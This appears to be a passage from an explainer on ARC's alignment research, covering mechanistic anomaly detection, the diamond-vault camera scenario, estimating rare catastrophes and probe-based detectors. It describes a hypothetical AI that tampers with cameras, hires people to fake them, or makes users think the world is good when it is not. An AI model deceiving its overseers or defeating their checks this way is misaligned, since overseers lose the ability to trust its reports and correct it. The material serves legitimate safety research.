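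ARC often avoided the question of what counts as an anomaly by studying an easier problem. In this problem, developers have a slow model they trust and a fast one they don't, and they must detect, without running the slow model, when the fast one would give a different answer. Matolcsi thinks even this may be infeasible. A strong chess program often chooses the same move as an exhaustive search through all possible games, but its internal computation may have no parts that correspond to steps of the search. Developers would then struggle to explain why the two normally agree, which would make it hard to detect a deliberately bad move.

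For new kinds of defence, ARC's proposal at the time was a version of the test that alters a plan and looks for an impossible picture. If the owners delete half the steps of an honest plan, the robber may get the diamond, but the cameras will still agree with each other. If they delete half the steps of a plan that tampers, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. A device that stops all tampering after any change would defeat this version too, and Matolcsi raises further doubts:

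- There are far too many possible deletions to try them all. A plan with 50 steps has about $10^{15}$ subsets. Matolcsi thinks an efficient search could probably deal with this.
- The AI might hire people to tamper with the cameras. Deleting some of its steps would then probably prevent the whole scheme or leave it intact.
- Deleting parts of the *explanation*, such as "the hired people will tamper with one camera", might solve that problem. But an honest defence also depends on facts such as gravity being constant, and nobody knows whether the picture would stay coherent without them.
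- If a robber is trying to fake the cameras and the AI is protecting them, deleting half the AI's steps leaves some cameras exposed. The picture becomes incoherent although the plan was honest. ARC accepts that this is a weakness and has no solution.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes the organisation's shift in 2025 towards the more specific goal of understanding a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the programme and "mostly on the back burner". It adds that nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

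The new work estimates how a computation behaves on average without assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones. The researcher's example is the share of whole numbers up to $2^{30}$ that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose you check 1,000 numbers and find that 520 have an even number. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 52% for the whole range. The new method starts from an argument that even and odd are equally common and that one number's result doesn't help predict another's. The 1,000 results then change the estimate only for the numbers checked, so the estimate for the whole range stays within about two millionths of a percentage point of 50%. If the argument is wrong, the remedy is to find the structure it missed and include it.

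This caution matters for a reporter that answers correctly whenever anyone can check. ARC hopes to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, even if it has never caused one in testing, and then to train the model until that estimate is acceptably low. It now has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network. Averaged over networks with random weights, the algorithm is more efficient than sampling. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms for such networks.

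Training gives a network structure that random weights lack, and the methods need information about that structure. According to the same account, ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. Finding the structure in a finished network may be impossible in the worst case, because most cryptographers believe one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no one can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record each structure as it forms.

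Even a perfect estimator would not be enough to show the vault's owners whether the diamond was there, because it needs a mathematical definition of a bad outcome. If that definition depends on what the cameras show, a successful fake counts as a good outcome. ARC's researcher describes the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good as a real technical problem on which ARC has recently spent very little time. *Returning to ARC* sets out Christiano's plan to spend his first six months back as executive director finding explanations of how networks behave and using them to detect misalignment.

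Owners who wanted a detector today would have to use something like the probes and distance measures from the experiments. Roger and colleagues suggest discarding a fixed share of the most suspicious plans and combining several detectors, which might be enough when the owners can tolerate occasional mistakes and learn from them. Johnston and colleagues also think such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but they think high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.
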